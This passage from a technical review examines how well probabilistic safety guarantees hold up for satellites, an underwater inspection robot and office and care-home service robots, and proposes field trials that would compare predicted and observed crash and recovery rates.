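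The safety check may also overstate how safe the planned policy is. At each step, its formula uses the action with the highest chance of staying safe, which may differ from the action the policy would take. The formula therefore gives the best safety that any policy could achieve. All the results come from simulation, and none of the tests starts below 300 km.

Zhao and colleagues simulate an underwater robot that inspects six mooring chains at an offshore wind farm and cleans them if necessary. Before each cleaning attempt, the robot looks for a plan with at most a 5% probability of catastrophic damage and enough energy to finish. At the third chain, two attempts failed. The robot updated its estimates after each failure, rejected some of its earlier plans and succeeded on the third attempt. This tests whether the robot can retry a task, but not whether it can return from an unsafe state.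 The 5% limit also applies to each attempt separately, so the risk for the whole mission can exceed 5%.

*Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) reports field experience with robots in offices and in an elder-care facility in Vienna. The robots worked for up to four months at a time and for more than eight months in total. They recorded how often they got from one place to another and how long it took, and the planner used these records to predict success at different times of day.

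The planner maximises the probability of finishing the task, then the progress on unfinished tasks, and only then minimises time. It sets no limit on accidents. Lacerda and colleagues report that for a delivery task in a building of more than 2,000 square metres, the model had about 11,000 states and the whole planning process took less than seven seconds. They do not compare the predicted probability of success with the observed one.

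In the model, a robot that is stuck and needs human help is in a dead end. If a movement fails, the robot's navigation software determines whether to try again and passes only the final result to the planner. The planner can send an undelivered object back to its sender, which restores the task but not safety.

| Application | Setting | Guarantee within the model | Main results reported | Return from an unsafe state tested? |
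|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE-FO satellites | simulation | probability of staying above 300 km | altitude and fuel use | no |
| Underwater inspection | simulation | at most 5% risk of catastrophic damage at each check | choice of plans and computing time | no |
| Service robots | field | highest probability of finishing the task | model size and planning time | no |

The Electric Elves deployment and the simulated tuning of ACAS X leave the same gap.

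### Field evidence that would settle the dispute

In a useful trial, the designer would record two predictions for each kind of deviation before the machine starts: a range for the probability of returning within the deadline and a range for the probability of a crash. The machine would log every deviation, including those from which it recovered without trouble. The researchers would then compare the predictions with logs from sites and seasons that contributed no data to the model.

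The trial should also compare a robust policy with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, and with a simple rule such as "always recover". Detecting a difference between crash rates of 1% and 0.25% with 80% probability would take about 1,700 flights under each policy. Small drones could make that many flights over an empty field. For machines that seldom deviate, engineers would have to provoke deviations and then check whether natural ones have similar outcomes.

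If the observed rates stayed within the predicted ranges at new sites, the defenders would have good evidence that planning for uncertainty works. If the rates fell outside the ranges but the model included those kinds of failure, designers would need wider ranges or more data. If most crashes came from events missing from the model, wider ranges would not have prevented them, and the critics would be right that designers can learn little about the real risk from the calculated limit.
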